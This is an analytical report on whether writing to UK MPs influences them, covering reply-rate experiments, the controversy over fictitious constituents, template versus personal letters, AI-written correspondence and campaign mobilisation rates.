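The reply rate for the pandemic emails depends heavily on what counts as a reply. It was 74% including MPs who only asked for the writer's postal address. These made up 54% of all MPs contacted, and the exchange ended there because the researchers never supplied an address. Only 21% of MPs addressed the question. (Bolet and Campbell later put the overall reply rate at 78%, but they also give rates of 72% and 76% for the two rounds of emails, which fit the 74% figure better.)

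If the writers had supplied an address, MPs could have replied substantively to anywhere between 21% and about 75% of the emails. Excluding the emails that led only to a request for an address, MPs replied to 45%. That is almost exactly the rate in the experiment with real constituents, although the MPs who asked for an address might have answered more often than the others if they had received one.

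### The writer's party, class and ethnicity

The pandemic emails differed in the writer's occupation, gender and apparent ethnicity, and in whether the writer claimed to support the MP's party. In the British results alone, none of these clearly affected whether an MP replied, counting a request for an address as a reply.

The researchers' colleagues sent the same message to German and Dutch legislators. Across the three countries, people who said they supported the legislator's party were about six percentage points more likely to get a reply than people who mentioned no party. Lawyers also did slightly better than cleaners on a scale that combined whether legislators replied with how quickly, fully and relevantly they did so. Ethnicity made no difference overall. The advantage for lawyers was largest in Britain, but that analysis left out the MPs who had asked for an address. If none of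 those MPs would have answered, the overall difference between lawyers and cleaners is small enough to be due to chance.

The advantage for party supporters is compatible with the finding that MPs treat people alike whether or not they agree with party policy. A loyal Labour voter can object to one Labour policy, and an MP still has a reason to keep that voter happy. The experiment with 102 MPs also could not have reliably detected an effect as small as six points. A constituent who supports the MP's party might gain a little by saying so.

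Bolet and Campbell also asked whether an MP's local roots matter, measuring the distance between birthplace and constituency. They reasoned that voters like local candidates, so an MP from elsewhere might have to win people over in other ways. MPs born nearby and far away were about equally likely to reply overall. But the estimated chance of a reply to a party supporter rose from 69% for the most local MPs to 82% for the least local. MPs born further away also seemed to favour women constituents, mainly because the women among those MPs did.

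These results are weak. The researchers tested four characteristics of the writer, and only gender had a statistically significant effect at the usual threshold. Party support passed only a looser one. With four comparisons, one or two apparent effects can easily arise by chance. The results justify further research, but they don't give constituents a good reason to consider an MP's birthplace when deciding whether to write.

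### The row over fictitious constituents

Further research is now difficult because of how MPs reacted to the pandemic emails. The ethics committee at King's College London, where Campbell and Bolet worked, first wanted them to tell MPs about the experiment in advance. They objected that this would change how MPs behaved, and agreed as a compromise to tell MPs afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Researchers had not had to do either in the earlier British experiments, which caused no public row.

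Many MPs were furious when the explanation arrived in early 2021. Sarah Owen, the Labour MP whose office's workload had more than tripled, complained in the Commons about fake casework. According to Hansard's *Points of Order Debate* (2021), the Deputy Speaker, Eleanor Laing, called it a "disgraceful situation" and said that the Speaker agreed with Owen. BBC News' *Fake emails sent to MPs totally unacceptable* reports that the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, called the emails "totally unacceptable". He also suggested that such a study might be a contempt of the House, an offence against Parliament that MPs can punish. One MP wrote to the researchers, "You have brought shame on your university", and 161 of the 650 MPs withdrew their data.

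Campbell apologised for the burden on staff. In April the head of King's acknowledged "shock and deep anger" and announced an independent review of how the university approves research, according to Research Professional News' *Provost admits researchers triggered “shock and anger” by faking emails*. King's College London's *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents* (2022) says Campbell had followed the policies of the university and the study's funder.

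The objection about wasted time is fairly weak, because two short emails are less than half a percent of what an ordinary MP's office probably receives in a week. Campbell and Bolet accept that they chose a bad time, but they argue that MPs hold too much power to be exempt from such tests, and that asking politicians whether they are biased won't reveal it. Philip Cowley, a politics professor quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Fake letters to politicians*, also thinks it is acceptable to test whether MPs reply. The complaint about deception is stronger, because staff who had worked through the pandemic learned that some of the worried people they had tried to help did not exist.

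Using real constituents removes much of the deception, though MPs still do not know they are taking part in an experiment. Bischof and colleagues argue that ethics committees should demand a strong justification for using invented people. They also describe a more open design, in which the researcher Landgrave invited legislators to take part in a survey in return for a donation to a scholarship fund. But politicians may well treat a researcher's invitation differently from a constituent's letter.

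Real constituents are also expensive to recruit. Campbell and Bolet calculated that they would have needed two in every constituency, or 1,300 people, and considerably more to compare ethnic groups. Bischof and colleagues' experiment reached fewer than a sixth of MPs, and its fieldwork ended before the row. The last emails in these four experiments were sent in December 2020, so the experiments cannot show how the current House of Commons treats policy emails, or what has changed since some MPs began drafting replies with AI.

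The withdrawals also damaged the results. MPs who withdrew their data may have been less responsive than the others, or more protective of hard-working staff. Bolet and Campbell found no sign that the smaller sample was unrepresentative, but they could compare only the characteristics they had recorded.

### What does a reply reveal about influence?

A good reply may matter to the person who receives it, whatever the MP does next. Soo, Weinberg and Dommett (2020) used a survey experiment in *One moment, please* to study whether the speed and quality of politicians' replies can affect the health of democracy. This is a separate question from whether constituents change politicians' minds, since a prompt, personal letter could increase a constituent's trust in politics even if it firmly rejects their request.

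A reply is very weak evidence of influence. If MPs reply about as often to people who disagree with their party as to people who agree, a constituent can infer almost nothing from a reply about which side the MP is on. A reply also doesn't show that the MP considered the argument, because staff can send a prewritten answer. An MP who never replies may still have noticed the email and raised the subject with a colleague, but these experiments would have counted that as a failure.

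Campaign groups that count replies should therefore compare their reply rate with the rate for ordinary emails. If one constituent of each of the 650 MPs wrote about AI risk and 300 received substantive replies, that would not be a breakthrough, because it is 46%, the same rate the volunteers got in 2018–19 when they wrote about Brexit and student finance. It would be more informative to count the MPs who promise to do something specific, such as table a written question, and then check how many do it.

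## Does an individually written letter count for more than a template?

MPs and their staff generally say they take an individually written letter more seriously than a template email, often because it takes more effort. Someone who spends an evening on a letter probably cares about the subject. A template takes only a few clicks to send, so the MP can't tell whether the sender cares just as much. But several hundred template emails can show that many constituents care at least a little, which a handful of letters can't.

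### The argument from effort

The argument assumes that people write when they think it is worth the trouble. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) describe the usual model, in which people send a request to government if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. They add that this model often describes a whole population well, even though individuals often don't behave this way. If so, an MP can learn something from the effort a message took as well as from its content.

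Suppose a letter takes an hour to write and a template takes a minute to send. An MP who receives five letters about a bill knows that at least five constituents cared enough to spend an hour on it, and an MP who receives 300 templates knows that at least 300 cared enough to spend a minute. Both groups spent five hours in total, so comparing total time doesn't settle which should count for more.

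The answer depends on what the MP wants to know. Suppose an MP receives five individually written letters and 300 template messages about a bill, and wants to know how many of the senders would change their vote over it. Suppose also that four of the letter writers would. If one in 50 of the template senders would too, that makes six, more than the four letter writers. If only one in 100 would, that makes three. The MP has no way of knowing the true proportion, or which of the 300 feel strongly.

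The MP also has to guess how many people feel the same but haven't written. If only one in a hundred constituents with strong feelings writes on their own initiative, five letters represent 500 people. The number of template letters depends much more on how many people the campaign group asked. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* reports a 2019 experiment with an anti-Brexit group in which 3.4% of supporters who got an email asking them to write to their MP did so, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. Organisers can ask for individual letters too, so five letters in the same week may come from five members of one local group.

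Effort is a poorer measure of concern when some people have more time than others. Andrew Watts, who worked for the former MP for St Ives, recalls that most people who wrote to the office were retired, and could not remember a single letter about school funding. Watts assumed that parents had better things to do, although a teacher suggested that they took their complaints to the head teacher instead. Most working parents find it harder to spare an hour than most retired people do, so a parent who cares just as much is less likely to write. *The end to governing in prose* (Loosemore, 2026) makes a similar criticism of public services. Many of them treat the effort of writing a claim as a rough sign of sincerity and need, an assumption that Loosemore thinks is often entirely false.

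A letter can also influence an MP's office regardless of the writer's sincerity. It may contain something the MP didn't know, such as how a policy has affected a local employer. Harper, the former parliamentary assistant, argues that a personal message also makes the MP and staff spend longer deciding how to respond, and therefore longer thinking about the issue.

### What MPs and their staff say

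nfpSynergy, a research company that surveys MPs for charities, asked them whether email campaigning was an effective way for charities to influence their work, and 41% agreed. A third agreed that email campaigns were likely to get them to take action. nfpSynergy's article about these results is undated, though it mentions a 2017 survey. It gives neither the number of MPs who answered nor the full wording of the questions.

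The other 59% don't necessarily consider email campaigns ineffective, since many of them may have no firm opinion. When nfpSynergy asked MPs whether they would rather receive multiple emails than multiple postcards on the same issue, 53% agreed and 23% disagreed, so about a quarter did neither. The article doesn't report any question that asked MPs to compare campaign emails with individual letters.

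Some of the MPs who were unimpressed by email campaigns objected that they took too little effort. A Conservative said that taking part was "too easy", so that "one doesn't really know how important it was to the constituent". Others complained about the number of emails, which often led them to send a stock response. A Labour MP wanted messages that were more personal to the constituency and didn't assume the MP knew nothing about the subject.

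A later nfpSynergy survey has a clearer sample. Alex Kopsch reports that the company asked 100 MPs in March, apparently of 2022, to name their favourite and least favourite charity campaigning tactics. Generic emails were the least favourite of 14%, and another 6% named bulk email campaigns. These figures may understate MPs' dislike of generic emails, because MPs had to think of an answer themselves and many who named something else may dislike them too. Some of the MPs who named emails may have meant those sent by charities themselves, not by constituents.

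Relevance to the MP's constituency was by far the most popular feature of a campaign, which 39% mentioned. A campaign group can put local statistics into a template, and a constituent can write a heartfelt letter that never mentions the area, so this finding doesn't quite show that MPs prefer individually written letters. MPs who say they want personal messages may partly mean messages about the place they represent.

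Interviews with MPs by the Social Change Agency, a consultancy that works with campaigners, produced similar findings. According to Younis's *Why mass email campaigns are failing*, which draws on the agency's 2018 report, MPs said that constituents with direct experience of a problem had the most impact on them. But they did not regard mass emails as the right way to hear from these constituents. Younis doesn't say how many MPs the agency interviewed.

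Some MPs doubted that real people were sending the emails. Esther Foreman, who wrote the report with Younis, told the 1922 Committee of Conservative backbenchers in 2016 that most MPs present believed robots generated much of charities' petitions and emails. This was her impression of a meeting, not a survey result. If it was accurate, those MPs gave the emails less credit than they would deserve under the argument from effort, since even a few clicks by a real constituent show some concern.

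Similar complaints go back to the early years of mass email. Queer Ideas' *A personal letter is worth a hundred impersonal emails* (2011) passes on advice from Robert Halfon, then a new Conservative MP, who was receiving 150 to 200 impersonal emails a day. The ratio in the title is a headline claim, not a measurement. Stella Creasy, a Labour MP, stopped answering mass emails the same year because doing so left her no time for anything else. ITPro's *Can technology improve our democracy?* quotes her as saying, "The signals are no longer there, it's just noise."

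However, the *2006 UK MP Survey*, which the e-campaigning consultancy FairSay carried out that April, found that MPs differed widely in how they treated each kind of message, and that much depended on the position they already held. FairSay estimated that any single approach would work with no more than half of them. Its summary doesn't give the number of MPs who took part.

This evidence shows what MPs say they prefer, which may differ from what influences them. MPs would like fewer templates, so they have a reason to call them useless, and few politicians like to admit that pressure works on them. One charity representative told the Social Change Agency to be sceptical of what MPs say. An MP can also find emails annoying and still act on them. Day (2025), in *What's the future of digital advocacy?*, recalls that Simon Burns, when he was a health minister, called his constituents "zombie-like"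 in a rant about a sudden influx of campaign emails, which shows that he had noticed them.

### The case for volume

Campaign groups reply that MPs notice the number of emails even when they don't answer each one. Best for Britain argues more modestly that after a campaign an MP can no longer say that none of their constituents are worried. A few messages are enough for that, even if the senders didn't write them. nfpSynergy also accepts, in both of its articles, that a large number of emails can show support in a constituency.

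Large numbers of emails probably impressed MPs more when they were rare. Day, who works for the digital agency More Onion, says that when mass emailing was new, about fifteen years ago, campaigners often heard that a sudden surge of emails had made politicians ask questions, contact party leaders and turn up to debates. MPs now expect these surges and have the staff and software to deal with them. Day concludes that volume is no longer enough on its own. The early successes are anecdotes, but it makes sense that MPs would pay less attention to mass emails as they became common.

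Email is still the standard tactic. In 2025 More Onion and Impact Stack, its campaigning platform, studied how groups campaign online. Over 100 non-governmental organisations answered their survey, according to Impact Stack's *Future of digital advocacy event*, and the researchers also reviewed the online actions that groups ask supporters to take. Two-thirds of these actions involved emailing someone in power, and 70% of those emails were meant for MPs, so nearly half of all the actions asked people to email their MP.

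The survey can show what campaign groups do and believe, but not what their emails achieve. More Onion earns money from these emails, as its product Impact Stack delivers thousands of them a week, so its admission that volume is not enough is more credible than a claim that its product works. But it also sells more sophisticated tools, which gives it some interest in persuading clients that simple ones are out of date.

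The Developer Society's *How lobbying forgot the humans* (2026) reports similar uncertainty. Keira Roth, who runs the digital agency, has been interviewing MPs, their staff and senior campaigners. When Roth asked a conference of digital campaigners how MPs' offices interpret the number of emails they receive, nobody agreed, even after some twenty years of mass email campaigns.

A better argument for templates is that they let people take part who would never write their own letter. Some have little time, and others find it hard to write in English or don't know how to address an MP. If MPs counted only individually written messages, they would hear less from these people. mySociety found that policy messages sent through WriteToThem, which blocks copies, came disproportionately from less deprived areas, while casework messages were spread more evenly. This gives some reason to worry, but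 template campaigns may have the same bias, and mySociety didn't compare the two.

Campaign groups also have their own reasons to get supporters to send template emails. Watts wondered why the office kept getting hundreds of identical messages when every guide to political campaigning advised against sending them. Some asked for free hospital parking for night-shift staff, which had been NHS policy for a decade. Watts found an explanation in a guide to charity communications, which said every email should ask supporters to do something, to keep them engaged. Supporters also have to give an address to message an MP, and the charity can keep it for marketing.

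Watts is hostile to these campaigns, having received their emails, but some campaigners partly agree with him. Blakiston Moore (2025), in *Questions to ask when using the ‘email to target’ (ETT) tactic*, says that groups overuse these emails and should not send them simply to engage supporters. Blakiston Moore leads campaigns at the Alzheimer's Society and used to be a senior parliamentary assistant. A charity that wants addresses may be satisfied with a campaign that has no effect on MPs, though this doesn't make the people who send the emails any less sincere.

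### Personalised templates

Many groups now ask supporters to change or add to a draft, to try to get a large number of messages that each show some effort. Harper's example is a Climate Coalition campaign that asked people to write one sentence about something they wanted to protect from climate change. Macmillan, the cancer charity, supplies local statistics and tips on what to include. In The Wildlife Trusts' *Change is possible, with your help*, the nature charities say they often provide a box for supporters' own opinions and stories, preferably linked to where they live.

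A template with an optional box for the sender's own reasons has an advantage over both a fixed template and a request for a full letter. Suppose 100 of the 300 template senders are willing to spend five more minutes explaining their reasons. If the campaign group requires this, the MP receives 100 personal messages and never hears from the other 200 people. With an optional box, the MP receives all 300 messages and can see which senders took more trouble. This works only if somebody in the office reads beyond the first few lines.

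Blakiston Moore doubts that a personalised email will always get an individual reply. On a national issue, staff may still group it with others that make similar points and send them all the same response. A local grassroots campaign is much more likely to get a genuine reply. AI risk is a national issue, so personalised emails about it will probably be grouped in the same way unless they contain something that a general reply clearly doesn't cover.

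The housing charity Shelter tried a more elaborate version in October 2024, before the Commons first debated the Renters' Rights Bill. Its supporters could choose which of several problems with the bill to raise with their MP. Impact Stack's *Shelter* reports that MPs used the emails to inform the debate. But Impact Stack uses this case study to promote its platform, and MPs might have made the same points after reading Shelter's briefings.

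Groups that use WriteToThem have to help supporters write their own messages. WriteToThem's *Building big impact locally* suggests prompting supporters with questions, such as whether they have anything in common with their MP and what convinced them that the issue mattered. mySociety's *Mass mobilisation of supporters with WriteToThem* describes how Power for People, which campaigned for a bill to help small local energy schemes, gave its supporters facts instead of a draft. Supporters first checked whether their MP already backed the bill. When the MP replied, the group advised them on how to continue the exchange.

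Power for People counted 322 MPs, almost half the Commons, as supporters of its bill, including 128 Conservatives. So a campaign without templates can attract wide support. But the count doesn't show that the individual letters were responsible, because the group also persuaded 110 local authorities and county councils to support the bill, and some MPs probably liked the idea already.

Campaigners for another bill say more explicitly, in mySociety's *The Climate and Ecology Bill is gaining traction* (2023), that a smaller number of personal messages achieves much more than a mass of identical ones, which MPs' offices can easily block. They may well be right, but they are drawing on experience, not a test, and mySociety has an obvious reason to publish the claim because it runs WriteToThem.

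### When AI can write every letter

AI can now write a different letter for every supporter. A campaign group could ask each person for a few details and produce 300 messages that make the same request in different words, with different local examples. Each would take the sender about as long as sending a template. WriteToThem's block on identical text would presumably not stop them, and staff could not tell them at first sight from letters that took an hour to write.

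AI-written letters weaken the argument from effort for everyone, including people who write their own. Suppose an MP receives 50 distinct letters about AI, five written by constituents and 45 by AI. If the MP can't tell which are which, the chance that any given letter took real effort is one in ten. A sensible MP would then give each letter little more weight than a template. The five people who spent an hour writing lose the most, and writing better would do little to help them, since good prose no longer takes much effort.

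An AI-written letter may still come from somebody who cares deeply. A constituent who thinks about a problem for weeks and then uses AI because they struggle with written English has made more effort than a reader can tell from the letter. AI makes it easier for such people to write, as templates were supposed to, and also lets them make their own points. Schmitz and colleagues consider it a benefit that AI makes government more accessible.

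American legislators could not easily tell emails written by people from emails written by an AI model far weaker than today's. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment that compared how often they replied to each. Legislators answered both at virtually the same rate on gun control and health policy, and answered the AI's emails more often on education. The experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show that either kind of email influenced anyone.

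Evidence from British MPs' offices is recent and thin. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026), who worked for an MP for 18 months, describes a growing number of campaign emails. Each took less than a minute to send, but the office needed hours to answer them, even with a bulk response. One member of staff estimated that half of all the emails their office received contained AI content, but this is a guess about a single office, and nobody can reliably detect AI text by eye. The campaign emails Davey complains about were mostly copied or click-to-send, so they aren't evidence that groups already generate a unique letter for each supporter.

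Davey also cites this year's survey of MPs' staff, who estimated they were receiving twice as many emails as the year before. The share struggling to meet the demands of the job rose from under half to 64%. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports 627 responses, a substantial number from a workforce of about 3,500. However, staff under strain may have been more likely to answer. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the growth in emails is due to AI.

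Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges across government and found 84 in 11 countries. They included only surges that officials or other credible sources had already attributed to AI, and they say their method can't establish cause. The surges include ones in British small claims and in consultations on local development plans. In almost all of them, people used AI to generate text and did the rest themselves.

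However, MPs and peers sent the government about 12% fewer items of correspondence in 2025 than in 2023, when they sent 206,515, according to official figures given by Robin Watts, the former civil servant. If MPs were already getting many more letters because of AI, they weren't passing the increase on to ministers. They may have been answering more letters themselves, or the surge may have come mainly in 2026.

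Campaign groups say little about whether they use AI to write to MPs. *How does 38 Degrees use AI in our communications?* (Priestley, 2026) says that staff may use AI to simplify paragraphs or suggest subject lines in the group's emails to supporters, and that people check the result. The article doesn't mention messages from supporters to MPs.

MPs could respond by making it harder to write to them. Schmitz and colleagues note that governments can quickly reduce demand by charging fees, limiting the number of requests or requiring people to appear in person, but that these measures often make access less equal. MPs who answer only posted letters, as Mike Reader says some do, have in effect chosen this approach. Having to buy a stamp and walk to a postbox makes writing slightly harder again, and excludes some people who find either difficult.

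Davey would rather let MPs' offices use AI to answer mass campaigns, so that staff have more time for work that needs human attention. But almost half the respondents in one poll Davey cites opposed any use of AI by MPs. Using AI this way would also bring about the "robots talking to robots" that Foreman feared in 2016, when MPs were already sending automated replies to emails they thought were automated.

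An MP can't learn what constituents think from either approach. For public services, Loosemore proposes that government rely less on what people write in their claims and, with their consent, more on what it already knows about them. MPs have no comparable record of people's opinions. The closest equivalent would be to survey a representative sample of constituents, whether or not they had ever written. Until MPs do that, they may give more weight to things AI can't yet easily do for a constituent, such as turning up at a surgery.

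### Has anyone compared the two?

MPs' stated preference for individual messages is well documented, but no UK study appears to have tested whether MPs do more in response to them than to templates. The nearest evidence is the 2018–19 experiment with real constituents, which had no mass campaign for comparison. The columnist in The House suspected that some MPs mistook the experiment's short emails for campaign messages. If so, a short email may gain little from being unique.

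A campaign group could test this by dividing constituencies at random, then asking its supporters in half of them to send a template and those in the other half to write their own letters. Both would make the same request, such as asking the MP to table a written question about AI safety, and the group would count the questions tabled in each half. Fewer supporters would write their own letters than send the template, but the comparison should include that difference because organisers have to decide what to ask of the supporters they have. In a third set of constituencies, supporters could send AI-written letters based on their own reasons.

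Such a test would need a large organisation, because few MPs table a question at a constituent's request and a small difference would be hard to detect. But it would not need fictitious constituents, which caused the row over the pandemic emails. In 2019 the anti-Brexit group randomly assigned more than 119,000 supporters to different requests and counted the emails they sent to MPs. Another campaign could use the same design and also count what the MPs did next.

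## Who writes to MPs, and how many can a campaign persuade to write?

When a campaign group emails its supporters and asks them to write to their MP, a few in every hundred are likely to do it. The best evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by People's Vote, which campaigned for a second referendum on Brexit. The group left a random fifth of the supporters it had selected off a mailing, so researchers could compare the people it asked with the people it didn't. Constituents who write to MPs about policy are unrepresentative of their constituency and tend to live in better-off areas.

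### The People's Vote experiment

In July 2019, People's Vote selected 119,362 supporters who had not yet used its online tool to write to their MPs, and whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. It divided them at random into five groups of almost 24,000. Four groups got an email linking to the tool, and the fifth, the control group, got no email. The control group could still find and use the tool, because it was prominent on the campaign's website.

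Within a week, 3,373 (3.5%) of the people who got an email wrote to their MP through the tool, compared with 29 (0.12%) in the control group. About 94% of the 3,373 wrote in the first three days, so an MP's office would have received most of its emails close together.

*Mobilising support when the stakes are high* estimates that the mailing produced 3,344 extra emails, by subtracting the control group's 29 emails from the 3,373 sent by the other four groups. But the control group was only a quarter of the size of those groups combined. At the control group's rate, about 116 of the people who got the mailing would have written anyway, so a better estimate is about 3,260. The correction is small, which shows that a campaign group can attribute nearly all the emails sent through its tool after a mailing to that mailing, unless something else is drawing people to the tool.

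One of the four researchers, Denise Baron, was working for People's Vote at the time, which is a conflict of interest. But the researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, and the main result is a simple count.

### Did the wording matter?

People's Vote sent four versions of the email. The basic version asked supporters to make sure their MP knew they wanted a final say on Brexit. The second added that their MP had not supported this in the last parliamentary debate on it, the third added a warning that time was running out, and the fourth included both additions. In each group, between 3.4% and 3.7% of supporters wrote to their MP, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

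The campaign had expected that naming the MP's position would help. Many people would not have known it. In a national survey, 36% didn't know where their MP stood on Brexit. Among people with Conservative MPs who thought they knew, only a third were right.

The quarter of supporters who had given money to the campaign did seem more likely to write if they were told by email that their MP disagreed with them. Other supporters were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The researchers looked for this difference only after finding no overall effect, so another campaign should test it before relying on it. Warnings about time made no difference to either group.

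Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* that people wrote because the campaign asked them and made it easy. That is a fair reading, but the experiment compared only a few versions of one easy request, so it doesn't show how many supporters would have spent an hour writing their own letter. That number would presumably be much lower.

### Were these emails really extra?

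Some supporters might have written to their MP by another route if People's Vote hadn't sent them to its tool. To check, the researchers looked at the number of messages sent each day through WriteToThem and found no noticeable change when the mailing went out.

WriteToThem is also too small to account for much of the effect. The average MP received 94 emails through it in 2018, according to mySociety's *Assessing success in Civic Tech* (2019), which comes to about 1,200 a week for the whole Commons. Even if all that traffic had stopped, the drop would have explained only about a third of the extra emails. In a stricter test, the researchers assumed that twice WriteToThem's usual traffic had moved to the campaign's tool, and still found an effect of about one percentage point.

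Neither check covers people who write directly from their own email account or by post. A supporter in the control group who did so would have counted as someone who hadn't written. The true effect on how many people write may therefore be somewhat smaller than 3.4 points, though it seems very unlikely that thousands of people would have written to their MP that week anyway.

### How many emails reach each MP?

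The extra emails went to 346 MPs, so each received nine or ten on average. That adds about 2% to the 400 to 500 emails an ordinary office probably has to deal with in a week. Staff might well notice ten similar emails in three days, but they could answer them all with one stored reply.

People's Vote could manage this because it had about 345 eligible supporters in each of these constituencies. An AI campaign with 50,000 supporters spread evenly over all 650 constituencies would have only 77 in each. If 3.4% of its supporters wrote, they would send 1,700 emails in total, or between two and three per MP.

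| Share of supporters who write | Emails from a list of 50,000 | Average per MP | List needed for ten emails per MP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.8 | 650,000 |
| 3.4% | 1,700 | 2.6 | 191,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 7.7 | 65,000 |

Many MPs would receive fewer emails than the average. Even if supporters were spread evenly across constituencies, chance alone would leave almost 50 MPs with no email and about 120 more with just one. Real supporters cluster, so even more MPs would probably get none. The campaign could say it had sent 1,700 emails to Parliament, which sounds impressive, but most MPs' staff would notice nothing unusual.

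At the same rate, a group would need almost 1,800 supporters in a constituency to get 60 emails to its MP. A small local group whose members all agree to write would probably find this easier than a national group relying on its mailing list. Repeated mailings would add to the total, but the experiment tested only one, and the people most willing to write would probably do so the first time.

### Would a campaign about AI do as well?

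An AI campaign may well get a lower rate, because Brexit in July 2019 suited this tactic exceptionally well. It dominated politics, the UK was due to leave the EU on a known date, and the campaign reminded supporters by email that more than a million people had marched for a second referendum that year. Supporters needed no technical knowledge to ask for another vote, whereas someone worried about AI may feel unsure of the arguments and fear that the MP will challenge them.

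How many people write also depends on the mailing list. About a quarter of the People's Vote supporters in the experiment had given money and a tenth had volunteered, so a list of people who once clicked on a petition about AI would probably do worse. Supporters may also have grown tired of such requests. FiscalNote's *Beyond the Send* (2026) reports that advocacy groups sent 15% more emails in 2025 than in 2024, but that a smaller share of recipients opened them or acted on them. FiscalNote sells advocacy software and its figures are mainly relevant to the United States, so they are only weak evidence about Britain.

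An AI group might also get a higher rate. People's Vote left out everyone who had already used its tool, and these were probably some of its keenest supporters. An AI group asking for the first time could still ask such people. The experiment also left out people whose MPs agreed with them, and American research suggests that people prefer writing to politicians from their own party. Brexit supporters and opponents were also hearing from many campaigns at once, while a small AI group may face little competition from other campaigns on the subject.

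A group with unusually committed members might get 10% or more of them to write, but such groups tend to be small. If 10% of a group's 2,000 members write, that produces 200 emails, far fewer than the 1,700 from the larger list.

### Who writes?

There are no good figures on the social background of everyone who writes to MPs. Surveys usually ask about a wider group of activities. In the 2015 British Election Study, 17% of people said they had contacted a politician or an official in the past year, according to mySociety. Older and better-educated people were more likely to have done so. Income and ethnicity made no significant difference once the analysis allowed for age and education.

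Official surveys in England find a similar pattern for what they call civic participation, which includes signing a petition, attending a rally and contacting an MP or councillor. The *Community Life Survey 2024/25* (2025) found that 37% of adults in the least deprived tenth of areas had taken part in the past year, compared with 28% in the most deprived tenth. The gap between occupations was wider, with 42% of people in higher managerial and professional jobs taking part, compared with 28% in routine and manual jobs. The *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) found that overall participation had risen from 34% to 38%. Signing a petition takes much less effort than writing to an MP, so the gaps may differ for letters.

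mySociety's WriteToThem Insights report found that most messages users sent to MPs were campaigning, its term for messages about policy, whereas casework was more common in messages to councillors. mySociety surveyed users about what their messages were for, then used machine learning and large language models to sort 5,400 messages from the third quarter of 2025 by topic.

Campaigning messages came disproportionately from less deprived areas. Casework was more evenly spread, but mySociety thinks it probably still under-represents the most deprived groups. People using the site for the first time were more likely to send casework. They were also more likely to get a response, possibly because MPs seem to answer requests for help more often than questions about policy.

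The older figures show the same pattern. Up to 2019, 55% of the messages that people sent MPs through the site came from the less deprived half of areas and only 7% from the most deprived tenth. Poorer areas accounted for a larger share of the messages to councillors, with 54% coming from the more deprived half.

These differences are between areas, and a well-off person can live in a deprived area. The data also come from a single website, which mySociety estimates carried about 1.6% of all contact with politicians and officials in 2015. They leave out most template campaigns, and the 5,400 messages may not be typical even of those sent through the site.

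If an AI campaign's supporters follow the older pattern, an MP whose constituency consists entirely of the most deprived areas would receive 0.7 times the average number of emails, or fewer than two from the list of 50,000. The gap is probably larger for policy messages alone, because the older figures include casework. So a volunteer in such a constituency may be the only person there who writes to the MP about AI.

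### Can an MP read the inbox as local opinion?

An MP who judges constituents' opinions by counting emails could be badly misled, mainly because only some people have a campaign group asking them to write. Suppose a constituency has 1,000 keen supporters of a bill to regulate AI and 1,000 equally keen opponents, and only the supporters belong to a group that emails them. At the rates in the People's Vote experiment, the MP would receive 35 emails for the bill and one against. The real imbalance would be smaller if some opponents wrote by other routes, which the experiment didn't count, but it would still be large.

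In the experiment, the mailing also had a bigger effect on supporters in constituencies where more people had voted to leave the EU. Supporters there were more outnumbered but more likely to write, so their emails would have given MPs a particularly poor idea of what most constituents wanted.

MPs misjudge public opinion, but their inboxes may not be the main reason. *Politicians vastly overestimate public opposition to climate policies, study finds* (therapytoronto.ca) describes a University of Cambridge survey of 100 sitting MPs in December 2024 and January 2025. On average, the MPs thought 18% of the public opposed grants or loans for home insulation, while polling found 6%. They guessed 38% for a tax on environmentally damaging products, while polling found 20%. Yet climate policy is one of the main subjects of campaign messages on WriteToThem, and most of these probably ask for more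 action. If MPs simply treated the messages they receive as representative of the public, they should have overestimated support.

MPs may already discount campaign emails, or hear more opposition from newspapers, businesses and colleagues. Lisa-Maria Tanase, who led the study, said in an article published by the trade association EIC that the people most likely to engage with politicians don't necessarily represent the majority. The survey didn't test whether emails caused the errors, but it found that MPs who thought the product tax was less popular were less willing to speak up for it, even after accounting for their own opinion of it.

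An MP could use constituents' addresses to give more weight to emails from under-represented areas, but this would change the count very little. Suppose 55% of emails come from the better-off half of a constituency and 60% of those support a bill, compared with 40% of emails from the other half. The raw count shows 51% support, and weighting the two halves equally gives 50%. Weighting by area also can't correct for the much larger difference between people who write and their neighbours who don't.

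Finding out why people wrote would be more useful. The politics professor Philip Cowley compared the post MPs received about the poll tax in 1990 with the emails they received in 2020 about Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser accused of breaking lockdown rules. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Why MPs' postbags have been so important in the Cummings row*, both were largely uncoordinated, personal, detailed and one-sided, and didn't come from the people who usually write to MPs. Ten messages like that probably reflect wider concern than ten prompted by a mailing. But Cowley also warns that the issues people write about may not be the ones that matter to most constituents. When a group prompted the emails, the MP can ask how many local people it contacted. Thirty emails from 300 people contacted suggest much stronger feeling than 30 from 3,000.

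A poll can show an MP what other constituents think, but politicians don't always make good use of polling. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions in two experiments. Only 11% looked at it in the first and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked judged opinion no more accurately afterwards. In the Cambridge study, showing MPs polls on some climate policies barely improved their guesses about public opinion on other climate policies. This tested whether MPs would apply the lesson more widely, so a poll about AI could still inform an MP about AI.

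## Does contact from constituents change what politicians do?

Contact from constituents can change how legislators vote, according to experiments in two American states. In New Hampshire, emails raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplaces by an estimated 20 percentage points, and in Michigan, phone calls raised their support for an anti-bullying bill by 11 or 12 points. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on British MPs, who vote under much stricter party discipline. Some British evidence suggests that constituents can get an MP to sign something or speak in a debate, but little of it suggests that they can often get one to vote against the party line.

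### Four kinds of effect

A letter about AI risk could lead an MP to notice the issue, take an easy public step such as signing an early day motion (EDM), do something that takes more time, such as speaking in a debate or tabling a written question, or vote differently. We can't infer much about one of these effects from evidence about another. For example, an MP may sign every EDM put in front of them but never vote against their party, or refuse on principle to sign EDMs but table questions every week.

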